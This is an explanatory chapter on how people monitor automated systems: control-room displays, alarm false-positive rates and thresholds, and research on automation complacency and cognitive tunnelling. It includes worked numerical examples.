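The review *Controlling Uncertainty* (Osman, 2010) proposes a framework for this whole field based on uncertainty. In this framework, people judge how uncertain they are about a system, and these judgements guide how they monitor and control it to reduce the uncertainty. The judgements are subjective, so an overseer who wrongly feels sure about a variable may stop checking it.

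People don't always follow the simple rule of looking at whatever they are least sure about. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that they sometimes seek out what they are uncertain about and sometimes avoid it. This mixed strategy was associated with faster decisions and did not impair learning, even though people gathered information more slowly. The researchers suggest that it saves mental effort.

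Making a system less predictable will not necessarily make its overseer explore more. *Approaches to Learning to Control Dynamic Uncertainty* (Osman, Glass and Hola) used a model of people's decisions and found no difference between highly and moderately uncertain environments in how much people relied on what they already knew, though their sensitivity to bad outcomes did differ. This does not contradict Osman's framework, which concerns how uncertain people feel.

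### When a look pays for itself

In most real systems, a single action can both control the system and provide information about it. Researchers use *observe-or-bet* tasks to separate these two functions. On each trial, one of two lamps comes on. The player can either observe which one, earning nothing, or bet on one without learning the result until the end.

Suppose one lamp comes on 80% of the time, but the player does not know which. A correct bet earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. A player who never looks is right half the time and earns nothing on average. A player who looks first and then always bets on the lamp that came on more often will earn

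points per bet = 1.2*p* − 0.6

where *p* is the chance of having picked the better lamp. After one look, *p* is 80%, so each bet earns an average of 0.36 points. More looks make the choice safer but leave fewer trials for betting.

| Looks | Chance of picking the better lamp | Points per bet | Total over 10 trials | Total over 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.36 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
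| 3 | 90% | 0.48 | **3.3** | 17.6 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.53 | 2.7 | **18.6** |
| 7 | 97% | 0.56 | 1.7 | 18.5 |

Looking three times instead of once means giving up two bets, worth 0.72 points together, but each remaining bet then earns about 0.12 points more. With 40 trials, the 37 remaining bets earn about 4.3 points more in total. With 10 trials, the seven remaining bets earn only 0.81 points more, which is barely more than the 0.72 given up. Looking is worthwhile if enough time remains to use what it reveals, so an overseer who will run a plant for years should explore it more thoroughly than someone covering a single shift.

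In this example, a second look is worthwhile only if the player is prepared to take a third. If the second agrees with the first, the player makes the same bet as before, and if it disagrees, the player has no reason to prefer either lamp.

The example also assumes that the lamps never change. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance on each trial that the two lamps swap roles. A player who is certain which lamp is better earns an average of 0.6 points per bet at first, but after 20 trials without looking, the average drops to 0.27. Some looks therefore have to come later, rather than all at the start as they should when nothing changes. An overseer has to keep checking a familiar gauge for much the same reason.

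Experiments suggest that people can learn to make this trade-off well, but not immediately. Tversky and Edwards (1966) reported that adults observe more than is optimal. Navarro, Newell and Schulze (2016), in *Learning and choosing in an uncertain world*, studied the task in static and changing environments and found that people can come close to the optimal amount of observing after several repetitions. A new overseer rarely gets to repeat the first weeks with a plant, so participants' early performance may be the better guide to what overseers do.

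Looking too much at first may be a smaller mistake for an overseer than for a player. In the 40-trial example, a player who looks seven times earns only 0.1 points less than one who looks five times, while a player who looks once earns 4.6 points less. But in a plant, a variable can go out of control while the overseer is looking elsewhere, which can't happen in the lamp task. A plant also usually gives some feedback after each adjustment, so the overseer can keep learning while controlling it.

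## Improving the display and delegating the watching to alarms

Operators who know a plant well often change its displays to make monitoring easier. In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns watched nuclear power plant operators do this during normal operation. Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* describes their first field study, at two Canadian plants. One control room relied almost entirely on hardwired analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer displays. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) describes a later phase in a newer, computer-based control room, where the researchers observed 11 operators for about eight hours each.

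### Finding the changes that matter

Roth concluded that monitoring during a normal shift is closer to problem solving than to the vigilance task people often assume it is. Readings change all the time, and the operator has to work out which changes mean something. In a vigilance task, the operator waits for a rare signal against a quiet background, and the main difficulty is staying alert.

Su and Yurcik, summarising the group's main paper from 2000, explain that operators had no fixed picture of normal to compare the readings with, because some component or instrument in the plant was always missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair. The same alarm could mean that a component had failed or that a technician was repairing it. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (2022) reports that the group also found more than half of the alarms were redundant.

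If the water level in the warming tank swings up and down while a technician is flushing the inlet pipe, the overseer can ignore it. On an ordinary day, the same swing would need investigating. The overseer cannot tell these cases apart from the level gauge alone. The nuclear operators got this kind of context from shift handovers, logs, calls to colleagues out in the plant and their own walks through it, and telling them to stay alert would not have replaced it.

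### How operators finish the design

Roth calls the operators' adjustments to their displays "finishing the design". The operators made important information easier to notice, removed meaningless changes and created information the designers had not provided. They also used the control room to remind themselves what to check.

Rescaling a graph can make a signal more salient. The steam valve's slow drift from 40% to 50% open is hard to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, but it spans half the height of one that runs from 35% to 55%.

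Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, describe a crew silencing meaningless alarms at a Brazilian nuclear plant. They observed five crews for about 24 hours during a planned shutdown and start-up. The alarm system did not distinguish between a running plant and one that was shut down, so instrument tests on the shut-down reactor set off one alarm after another. To stop the noise, the crew had to disable the buzzer inside an equipment rack, which broke the rules. Carvalho and colleagues thought this helped, since the crew knew the reactor was already off. But the tests were also stopping some equipment, and the reactor operator said he could not tell those stoppages from real problems.

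Operators sometimes create new information by setting up an extra indicator or alarm. An overseer who is draining the warming tank to a quarter full could move the low-level alarm to that point, then do something else until it sounds.

Mumaw and colleagues described how operators left a chart recorder's door open as a reminder that its reading needed more attention than usual. The open door stood out from the closed ones around it, so nobody had to remember which chart to check.

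*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a 1998 paper on the same 88 hours of observation, adds that operators chose strategies that kept their workload manageable. The researchers saw operators adapt their displays at several plants, which is good evidence that operators do this but much weaker evidence that the changes prevent accidents, since observers rarely see a serious fault during a normal shift.

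Each strategy can also cause trouble later. If the tank's overseer forgets to reset the low-level alarm, the next shift will get a late warning of a leak. A colleague who does not know why a recorder door is open may close it.

### Seeing a plant through a few screens

Operators in the computer-based control room used many of the same strategies as those in the older ones, but usually had to carry them out differently. In an older control room, each instrument has a fixed place and stays visible to anyone nearby. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) describes a Canadian plant where one open room held the panels for four reactors, so each operator could also follow the other three.

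A computer console hides most of its information at any moment. Kluge mentions systems with 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overview displays, while many operators work with three or four screens. An operator with four screens sees about 0.4% of those displays at once. Researchers call this the *keyhole effect*.

According to *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, operators with wired panels have to find ways to get more information from a fixed display, while operators with computer systems have to narrow a huge number of possible arrangements down to a few that suit the situation. Those using computer systems therefore need to know more about the interface, as well as about the plant.

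The NRC's *Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) identifies two ways that finding and arranging displays can interfere with running a plant. Operators may give the screens so much attention that they have too little left for the plant, or they may concentrate on the plant and not call up a display they need. The report drew on published research, interviews, visits to seven facilities and two simulator studies, and found signs of both problems.

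Operators often kept using whatever was already on the screen instead of looking for a better display, even when they were not busy. Some did not know where the information was or how to set up the display, and many said they had received little or no training in this. Some also permanently dedicated each screen to one purpose, which in effect recreated part of the old wall of instruments.

These problems are not a reason to return to analogue panels. In a separate NRC study, crews in a training simulator used an advanced alarm system, computer-based procedures and a graphic display of the plant. The new systems reduced their workload and supported their performance, but also changed how crew members worked and communicated. How much a computer display helps seems to depend on what its designers put on each page.

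### Displays built around physical constraints

A traditional control room display is a *mimic diagram*, a drawing of the pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. It shows where things are, but the operator has to work out whether the readings make sense together. *Ecological interface design* is a method for displaying the relationships between readings directly. Designers first analyse what the plant must do and which physical laws govern it, such as the conservation of mass and energy. They then choose graphics that let operators see when the readings are inconsistent with those laws.

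For the warming tank, a designer could draw two bars side by side. One would show the heat a clean coil should deliver at the current valve opening, and the other would show the heat the water is gaining, calculated from its flow and its inlet and outlet temperatures.

| Condition | Valve opening | Heat expected from a clean coil | Heat gained by the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean coil | 40% | 40 units | 40 units |
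| Scale blocking half the heat | 80% | 80 units | 40 units |
| Clean coil, inflow at 10 °C | 50% | 50 units | 50 units |

The bars differ when the coil has scale on it but match when the valve has opened only because the inflow is cold. The overseer no longer has to remember a formula or combine readings from different pages.

A second pair of bars could compare the water entering the tank with the water leaving. The level controller would make up for a small leak, but the bars would show more water entering than leaving.

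Such a display can also reveal faults that the designer never thought of, because any fault that upsets the balance will separate the bars. The overseer still has to find the cause, because uneven heat bars could mean scale on the coil, low steam pressure or a faulty thermometer. The display also needs enough sensors to calculate both sides of the balance, so it cannot show heat bars for a tank without an inlet thermometer.

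### Testing the displays with licensed operators

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested such displays in a full-scale simulator in Norway. They recruited six crews from the nuclear plant on which the simulator was based. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so they analysed the performance of one operator from each crew.

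Each operator worked through six scenarios, two with each of three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computer version of the panels in the real plant, the advanced set added small trend graphs and other graphics to its mimic diagrams, and the third set was ecological. All three had the same alarms. With each set, the operator faced one disturbance that the plant's procedures covered and one that they did not.

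The researchers split each scenario at the first alarm. The operator had five to ten minutes before the alarm to notice that something was wrong, and usually 30 to 40 minutes afterwards to deal with it. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had listed in advance as the best response, and the researchers adjusted the scores for how hard the operators found the work.

The ecological displays clearly helped only with monitoring for an unanticipated event before the first alarm. Differences between the displays were negligible for events that the procedures covered, and also after the alarm. The combined effect of display, type of event and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and explained about 12% of the variation in scores.

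This pattern makes sense because designers of ordinary displays choose what to show based on the faults they expect. Their displays should work well for those faults, and an ecological display should have an advantage when the fault is unanticipated. But the theory also predicted that operators using an ecological display would handle unanticipated faults better after the alarm, and Lau and colleagues did not find that.

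The experiment is encouraging but small. Each operator faced only one unanticipated event with the ecological displays, so the main result depends on six runs. The expert who scored them watched the operators and presumably knew which displays they were using. But the operators knew the traditional layout from their own plant and had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, which should have put the ecological displays at a disadvantage.

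### What an alarm takes over

Overseers have to keep looking at a display, whereas an alarm checks a signal for them and alerts them when the signal crosses a set limit. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) explains that a sound can interrupt people wherever they are looking, and a flashing light then guides their eyes to the right place. However, some operators fail to notice the sound of even a critical alarm when a demanding task takes up their attention.

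Someone has to choose an alarm's signal and limit in advance. If the overseer of the warming tank sets an alarm on the water temperature at 58 °C, it will sound on day 62, when the water is already cooling. An alarm on the steam valve at 80% will sound twelve days earlier.

Some important signals have no alarm. During the start-up that Carvalho and colleagues observed, an auxiliary tank began to leak when the reactor was at about a third of full power. A low level in that tank could have triggered an automatic reactor shutdown. The control room had no alarm for the level, only a chart recorder on a panel far from the main desk. A worker walking around the plant noticed the leak and phoned the control room.

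Adding alarms is an obvious response to such a case, and computers make it easy. Control Global's *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker* describes process plants that went from 150 alarm lights to more than 2,000 computer alarms. Suppose each alarm has a one in 1,000 chance of sounding needlessly in any minute. A plant with 150 alarms would get about 72 needless alarms in an eight-hour shift, and a plant with 2,000 would get 960, or two a minute.

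A real fault can produce far more alarms than an operator can read. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could make 500 alarm indicators change in the first minute, or about eight a second, and more than 800 within two minutes. Most of those alarms may be correct, because one failure quickly pushes other parts of the plant outside their limits, but they don't show the operator which change came first.

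### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds if the fault is rare. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm sounds in 95% of the checks with a fault and 5% of those without one. In 100,000 checks, it would sound 95 times when there was a fault and 4,995 times when there wasn't, so about 98% of the alarms would be false.

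| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real. An alarm still raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 1.9%, but an overseer who investigates every alarm will find nothing about 98% of the time.

Detecting more faults would barely change this, since only 2.0% of alarms would be real even if the alarm caught all 100 faults. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

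A second signal also helps if its errors are independent of the first signal's. Suppose two alarms are each as accurate as the one in the table, and the overseer responds only when both sound. Both would sound for about 90 of the 100 faults, five fewer than a single alarm would catch, and false alarms would fall from 4,995 to about 250. About 27% of the joint alarms would be real.

The same arithmetic applies to any rare event, including the actions of AI agents that automatic monitors flag for a person to review.

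### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

An overseer can use an alarm in two ways. They can act when it sounds, which the researcher Joachim Meyer called *compliance*. They can also take its silence as a sign that all is well and attend to something else, which he called *reliance*. An overseer may do one without the other, for example by investigating every alarm but still checking the gauge between alarms.

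In the table, the alarm is much more reliable when it is silent than when it sounds. A fault is present in only five of the 94,910 silent checks, or about one in 19,000. An overseer might therefore reasonably be sceptical of each alarm but spend little time checking while it is silent. However, the alarm gives the overseer no help with those five faults, and it would also be silent if it had lost power.

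Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms should reduce compliance, with people responding more slowly or ignoring the alarm. Misses should reduce reliance, with people checking the readings themselves and having less time for other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did a tracking task while monitoring a system for failures with the help of an automatic alarm. Some students had an alarm that tended to give false alarms, and others had one that tended to miss failures. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

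One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An overseer hears a false alarm and finds nothing wrong, but may never learn of a miss. After many false alarms, people may decide that the device is unreliable and stop trusting its silence as well. That would be a mistake in the example above, because the alarm's silence is almost always right even though the alarm is usually wrong when it sounds.

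The experiment shows that a designer cannot assume that extra false alarms are harmless as long as the alarm catches more faults. It does not show that false alarms are worse than misses in a real plant, because students in a laboratory meet far more failures per hour than plant operators do, and missing one has very little consequence for them.

### Choosing the threshold

Designers often have to trade false alarms against misses when they choose the reading at which an alarm sounds. Suppose a pump bearing's temperature averages 50 °C normally and 53.3 °C when there is a fault, with readings varying randomly around each average with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

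The table shows four possible thresholds for 100,000 checks with 100 faults. Each false alarm has a penalty of 1 unit, and each missed fault has a penalty of either 100 or 1,000 units.

| Threshold | Faults detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.8 °C | 99 | 21,165 | 0.5% | 21,200 | 21,800 |
| 51.65 °C | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 5,500 | **10,000** |
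| 52.5 °C | 79 | 620 | 11% | **2,800** | 22,100 |
| 53.3 °C | 50 | 48 | 51% | 5,100 | 50,400 |

If a miss counts as a loss of 100 units, 52.5 °C is the best of the four thresholds. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, the best is 51.65 °C, which gives the same results as the alarm in the earlier example. An alarm can therefore have the right threshold even when 98% of its alerts are false. Raising the threshold until half of the alerts were real would miss half of the faults.

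The general rule is to sound the alarm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance of a fault given the reading, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. When M is 1,000 and F is 1, the alarm should sound as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.1%. Reasoning of this kind helps explain why, as *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* reports, designers in many fields accept a large number of false alarms to avoid misses.

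However, the calculation assumes that the overseer investigates every alarm. If a miss costs 1,000 units and the overseer ignores a random half of the alarms at 51.65 °C, the overseer investigates only about 48 faults and the total cost rises to about 55,000. If the overseer would respond to every alarm at 52.5 °C, that threshold would then be better, as it would be whenever the overseer would respond to fewer than about 87% of the alarms at 51.65 °C. A designer who sets the threshold without finding out how people respond can therefore make the plant less safe by making the alarm more sensitive.

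An alarm with several levels can reduce this conflict. Su and Yurcik cite an experiment in which people trusted warnings with three or four levels more than those with two. With the pump, a quiet caution could appear above 51.65 °C and a loud warning above 53.3 °C. About half of the warnings would be real, but fewer than 1% of the cautions would be. The overseer could respond to a warning at once and, after a caution, recheck the bearing a little later.

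Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and misses, which changing the threshold cannot do. If the errors in successive readings of the bearing are independent, averaging four readings halves the random variation. An alarm set at 51.65 °C would then catch nearly every fault and give only about 50 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. It would also sound later because it would need the extra readings. That delay might be acceptable for a bearing that heats up over hours, but not for one that seizes within a minute.

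Alarm systems can also use context to separate faults from harmless changes. A system that detected that the Brazilian reactor was shut down could have silenced the alarms that the tests set off. But automatic suppression can hide a real failure that happens during a test or repair. Operators at one highly automated plant that the NRC visited could call up the suppressed messages, but they first had to suspect that there was something to look for.

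## Checking too seldom in calm and too narrowly in a fault

When an alarm stays silent for weeks, the overseer has good reason to look at something else, but may then check so seldom that a fault can develop unseen. Once a fault appears, the overseer may watch the faulty part so closely that everything else goes unchecked. An eye tracker would show long gaps between looks at the automation during the calm period, then many looks at one part of the plant and hardly any at the rest after the fault.

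Researchers use *complacency* to mean checking automation less often than its reliability and the consequences of a miss warrant. The term doesn't imply that the person is smug or careless, as it can in everyday speech. Researchers disagree about whether experiments have ever shown complacency in this sense.

### Automation that misses some malfunctions

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch.

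For one group, the routine always caught about 88% of the malfunctions, and for another it always caught about 56%. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected roughly 33% of its failures, while people whose routine varied in reliability detected roughly 82%.

In a second experiment, participants had no steering or fuel to manage. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures well enough, so the trouble came from other work competing for their attention.

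Failures are even easier to overlook when they are very rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. People who overlooked the failures ended up trusting the automation more, and those who noticed them trusted it less. An overseer who never learns of a miss will count it as a success and have even less reason to check next time.

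### What an ideal monitor would miss

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such results complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. A missed failure shows only that the person was not looking at the right moment, and someone with several things to watch must sometimes look elsewhere. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the person looked less often.

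An example shows how much even an ideal monitor can miss. Suppose each failure is visible for 10 seconds, missing it costs 100 points, and each look costs 1 point because the steering suffers. The monitor looks whenever the steering allows, so the looks come at random moments, on average T seconds apart. The chance that none of them falls within the 10 seconds is e^(−10/T). If the automation lets f failures through per second, the average cost per second is

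1/T + 100 × f × e^(−10/T)

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the cost of missed failures. The total is lowest when

e^(−10/T) = 1 ÷ (1,000 × f)

The left side is the share of failures that the ideal monitor misses.

| Failures the automation lets through | Ideal average gap between looks | Share the ideal monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 minutes | 4 seconds | 9% |
| 2 in 10 minutes | 8 seconds | 30% |
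| 1 in 10 minutes | 20 seconds | 60% |
| 1 in 20 minutes | Never looks | 100% |

As the automation gets better, the ideal monitor looks less often and misses a larger share of the failures that remain. In the last row, the monitor misses all of them but isn't complacent, because looking would lose more points than it saved. This result depends heavily on the penalty for a miss. If the penalty were 10,000 points, the ideal monitor in the last row would look often enough to miss only about 1% of failures.

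The 34% detection rate with near-perfect automation therefore does not prove that participants were complacent. Researchers rarely tell participants in laboratory experiments how much a miss matters compared with a lapse in their other work, so nobody can say how often they should have checked.

The objection explains less well the difference that Parasuraman and his co-workers found. On average, the varying automation let through more failures than the better constant routine and fewer than the worse one. If only the number of failures mattered, people with varying automation should have detected a share between those of the two constant groups. They detected a far larger share than the constant groups as a whole, so something about constancy itself seems to have reduced checking. Even so, the people with constant automation may have checked about the right amount while the others checked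 more than was worthwhile, and counting missed failures cannot settle whether they did.

### Measuring how much people check

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the experiment while recording eye movements. They also built a model of ideal checking for the task, described in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. When they applied it to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a monitoring pattern with a higher penalty, but the pattern became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused the poor detection, monitoring should have moved away from the ideal.

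In their model, the best checking strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the table the best gap between checks doubles when the automation improves. Both results are possible because the ideal depends on what the monitor can do. If the monitor in the example could look exactly every 10 seconds, they would catch every failure, and that gap would be best whether the automation let through seven failures or two. A researcher who says that people check too little needs to defend both the chosen ideal and the measurements.

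A more direct approach is to count what people inspect before they accept a computer's advice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a simulated process plant and an aid that diagnosed its faults. Participants could verify each diagnosis against plant readings before acting on it, and the researchers recorded which readings they checked. Participants verified too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have verified least. This comes closer to meeting Moray and Inagaki's demand, because the standard, full verification, does not depend on whether anything went wrong. That standard is still demanding, since full verification is ideal only if acting on a wrong diagnosis would do enough harm to justify the time.

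People can also check often enough overall but divide their checks poorly. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, although the least reliable one produced most of the failures, so they may have checked that display too seldom and another too often. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

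Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review links complacency to *automation bias*, in which people follow wrong advice from a decision aid or fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and gives attention a central role in both. Telling experienced overseers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much. But the finding about experts does not refute Moray and Inagaki, since experts would also look less if that were sensible.

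### Whether complacency is a trait

Some psychologists have looked for the cause in personality. *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 students filled in questionnaires about complacency, proneness to boredom and everyday lapses of attention, then did a monitoring task while also steering and managing fuel. Students with high complacency scores did worse at both monitoring and steering. If they had been neglecting the automation to concentrate on manual work, their steering should have been better, or at least no worse.

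The complacency score also correlated at 0.71 with the score for everyday lapses, so the two shared about half their variance. The questionnaire may therefore partly measure general absent-mindedness, which is different from trusting a machine too much but might still be useful to an employer choosing overseers.

Accident investigators use "complacency" even more loosely. Aerossurance reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers, it coded 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In a 2015 near miss near Doncaster, a team walked back from its work site while trains were running. The team had done the same earlier that day without trouble and assumed it would be safe again.

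The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed asking whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction is useful because an overseer who doesn't know that the automation can fail needs information, while one who knows and still doesn't look may have too much else to do.

### Airline pilots who looked and did not understand

Even a complete record of where people look doesn't show whether they understood what they saw. An airliner's autopilot and automatic throttle have several modes that control the aircraft differently. They sometimes change mode without a command from the pilot, and the main sign of the change is a short label on the instrument panel. Mumaw and Billman describe an automatic throttle that goes into a mode called HOLD and stops managing airspeed. One measure of monitoring is whether the pilot looks at the label after the change,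 but a pilot can look at it without realizing that the throttle has stopped managing airspeed.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots. In a full simulator, each pilot flew a one-hour scenario with events designed to cause trouble with the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded what they did and tested how well they understood the system.

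The pilots watched basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the labels showing what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

A pilot who checks speed and altitude will usually see the effect of a wrong mode eventually, which may be why pilots can neglect the mode labels on most flights without harm. But the delay matters if the aircraft is close to the ground.

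Looking more often would have helped only the pilots who missed the label. Others saw it but didn't understand what it meant, which the researchers attributed partly to gaps in pilots' knowledge of complicated modes and to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see. The researchers deliberately chose difficult events, so the study shows how monitoring fails but not how often it fails on ordinary flights.

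### Staying with one fault

In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 became so absorbed in finding out whether their landing gear had failed that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, list this crash and Three Mile Island among disasters in which people concentrated on one task and neglected a more important one. Researchers call this *cognitive tunnelling*, fixation or lockup.

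Moray and Rotenberg (1989), in *Fault Management in Process Control*, recorded people's eye movements and control actions as faults occurred in a simulated heating plant with several subsystems. When a fault appeared, the operators concentrated on the subsystem that had it. If a second fault appeared elsewhere, they tended to finish with the first before dealing with the second, even when they had already looked at the displays that showed it. Counting looks alone would suggest that these operators had noticed the new fault, so researchers also have to measure how long people take to act.

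Dealing with faults one at a time is often sensible, because anyone who leaves a diagnosis half-finished has to remember the readings or collect them again. The mistake is to take the faults in the order they arrive. Suppose the overseer of the warming tank needs eight minutes to fix a temperature fault, and each minute of lukewarm water causes a loss of 1 unit. As the overseer starts, the inlet valve sticks open. Closing it by hand takes three minutes, but if it stays open the tank will overflow in ten, causing a loss of 100 units.

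| Order | Temperature fixed after | Valve closed after | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 8 minutes | 11 minutes, too late | 108 units |
| Valve first | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 units |

If the temperature fault took only six minutes to fix, the overseer could fix it and still close the valve in time. Moray and Inagaki's standard therefore applies here too. To show that someone stayed too long with one fault, a researcher has to show that switching earlier would have been better.

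### A model of when people switch

Wickens, who helped develop SEEV, and his co-workers adapted that model of where people look into a model of which tasks they work on, called "strategic task overload management" (STOM). It describes how someone with more tasks than they can do at once repeatedly chooses between staying with the present task and switching to a waiting one. A task's priority, interest, difficulty and salience influence the choice.

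Wickens and colleagues set the weights by combining results from 31 experiments. Across 25 estimates of how often people switched tasks, people stayed with their current task about 60% of the time. They also chose the easier of two tasks about 63% of the time. The researchers had too few studies to weight the other attributes reliably.

This is good evidence that people dislike switching, but it doesn't explain disasters like the Everglades crash. Someone who chose to stay 60% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of staying through ten choices in a row. For an even chance, they would have to stay 93% of the time. Most of the experiments also used simple tasks with choices about a second apart, and in many, participants were told to do each task equally often in random order. We don't know how the figure translates to a control room, where a person may work on one fault for ten minutes.

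Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested the model with more realistic work in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. More than 50 students supervised the air supply of a simulated spacecraft while moving a robotic arm by hand or with an autopilot. In six trials of about six minutes each, a decision aid helped them diagnose a fault in the air supply. In the seventh, the aid unexpectedly gave no diagnosis.

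The students gave the air supply more attention when it had a fault, and when the arm was on autopilot. Among those with the autopilot, attention to the air supply during a fault rose from 73% to 83% when the aid failed. Safety rules required them to stop the arm whenever the air supply needed more than a glance, so this was not necessarily tunnelling. Once the other task is safe, an overseer can concentrate on the fault.

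STOM accounted for 96% of the variation in attention across the eight conditions of the experiment. But the researchers reached that figure only after changing the model. The original formula was

attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

and the one that fitted was

attractiveness = interest + salience + difficulty

After seeing the results, the researchers left out priority and reversed the effect of difficulty. Each of the four attributes can count for a task, count against it or be left out, which gives 80 possible formulas. With only eight data points, one of these formulas could easily fit well by chance. Some of the inputs were also weak. The ratings of interest and salience during a fault came from 11 participants, and the researchers estimated part of the difficulty from another analysis.

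Wickens and colleagues suggest that people choose the easier of two waiting tasks but are reluctant to leave a difficult one once they have started it. This fits the accidents well, since a puzzling fault is hard to leave, and it is worth testing on new data.

They were also puzzled that priority seemed to matter so little. Priority had little chance to show an effect in this experiment because the instructions had told everyone that the two tasks were equally important. In a more informative earlier test of STOM, with four tasks, people preferred easier tasks and priority again appeared to have little influence. The researchers think this is because people feel a task's difficulty and interest the whole time they are doing it, but hear about its priority only once, in the instructions. If so, a rule such as "always watch the altitude" may need a reminder on the display during an emergency.

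### Remedies and what they achieved

Varying the automation's reliability produced the largest improvement in the 1993 experiment, but a designer would have to make good automation worse to copy it. The better constant routine let 12% of malfunctions through. Based on the rounded detection rates, a person would miss 67% of those, or about 8% of all malfunctions. The varying routine let 28% through on average, and people missed 18% of those, or about 5% of all malfunctions. The worse automation gives a slightly better overall result, although the person has more than twice as many failures to catch.

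Varying the automation's reliability loses its advantage when the automation is very good. If the automation missed only one malfunction in 1,000 and the overseer missed 67% of those, fewer than 0.1% of malfunctions would go undetected. If it were made to catch only 56% of malfunctions half the time, about 4% would go undetected, even if the overseer caught 82% of those it missed during those periods. Varying reliability is therefore more useful for studying how people learn to monitor than for improving monitoring in a real plant.

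Returning the task to the operator from time to time is more practical. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants did the monitoring task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session and detected more of the automation's failures after it took over again. Manual periods should also help operators keep the manual skills that Bainbridge feared they would lose. They add work, so an overseer would need to schedule them when little else is happening.

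*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces this benefit and the effect of varying reliability with a computer model based on networks of simple connected units. Such a model has no attitude towards its work, so its results show that a pattern that looks like carelessness can come from ordinary learning, which supports Moray and Inagaki's position.

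Training with failures also helps to some extent. In the experiment by Bahner and her co-workers, some participants experienced rare failures of the decision aid during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, conclude in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both conclusions can be true if trained people check more but still sometimes accept wrong advice.

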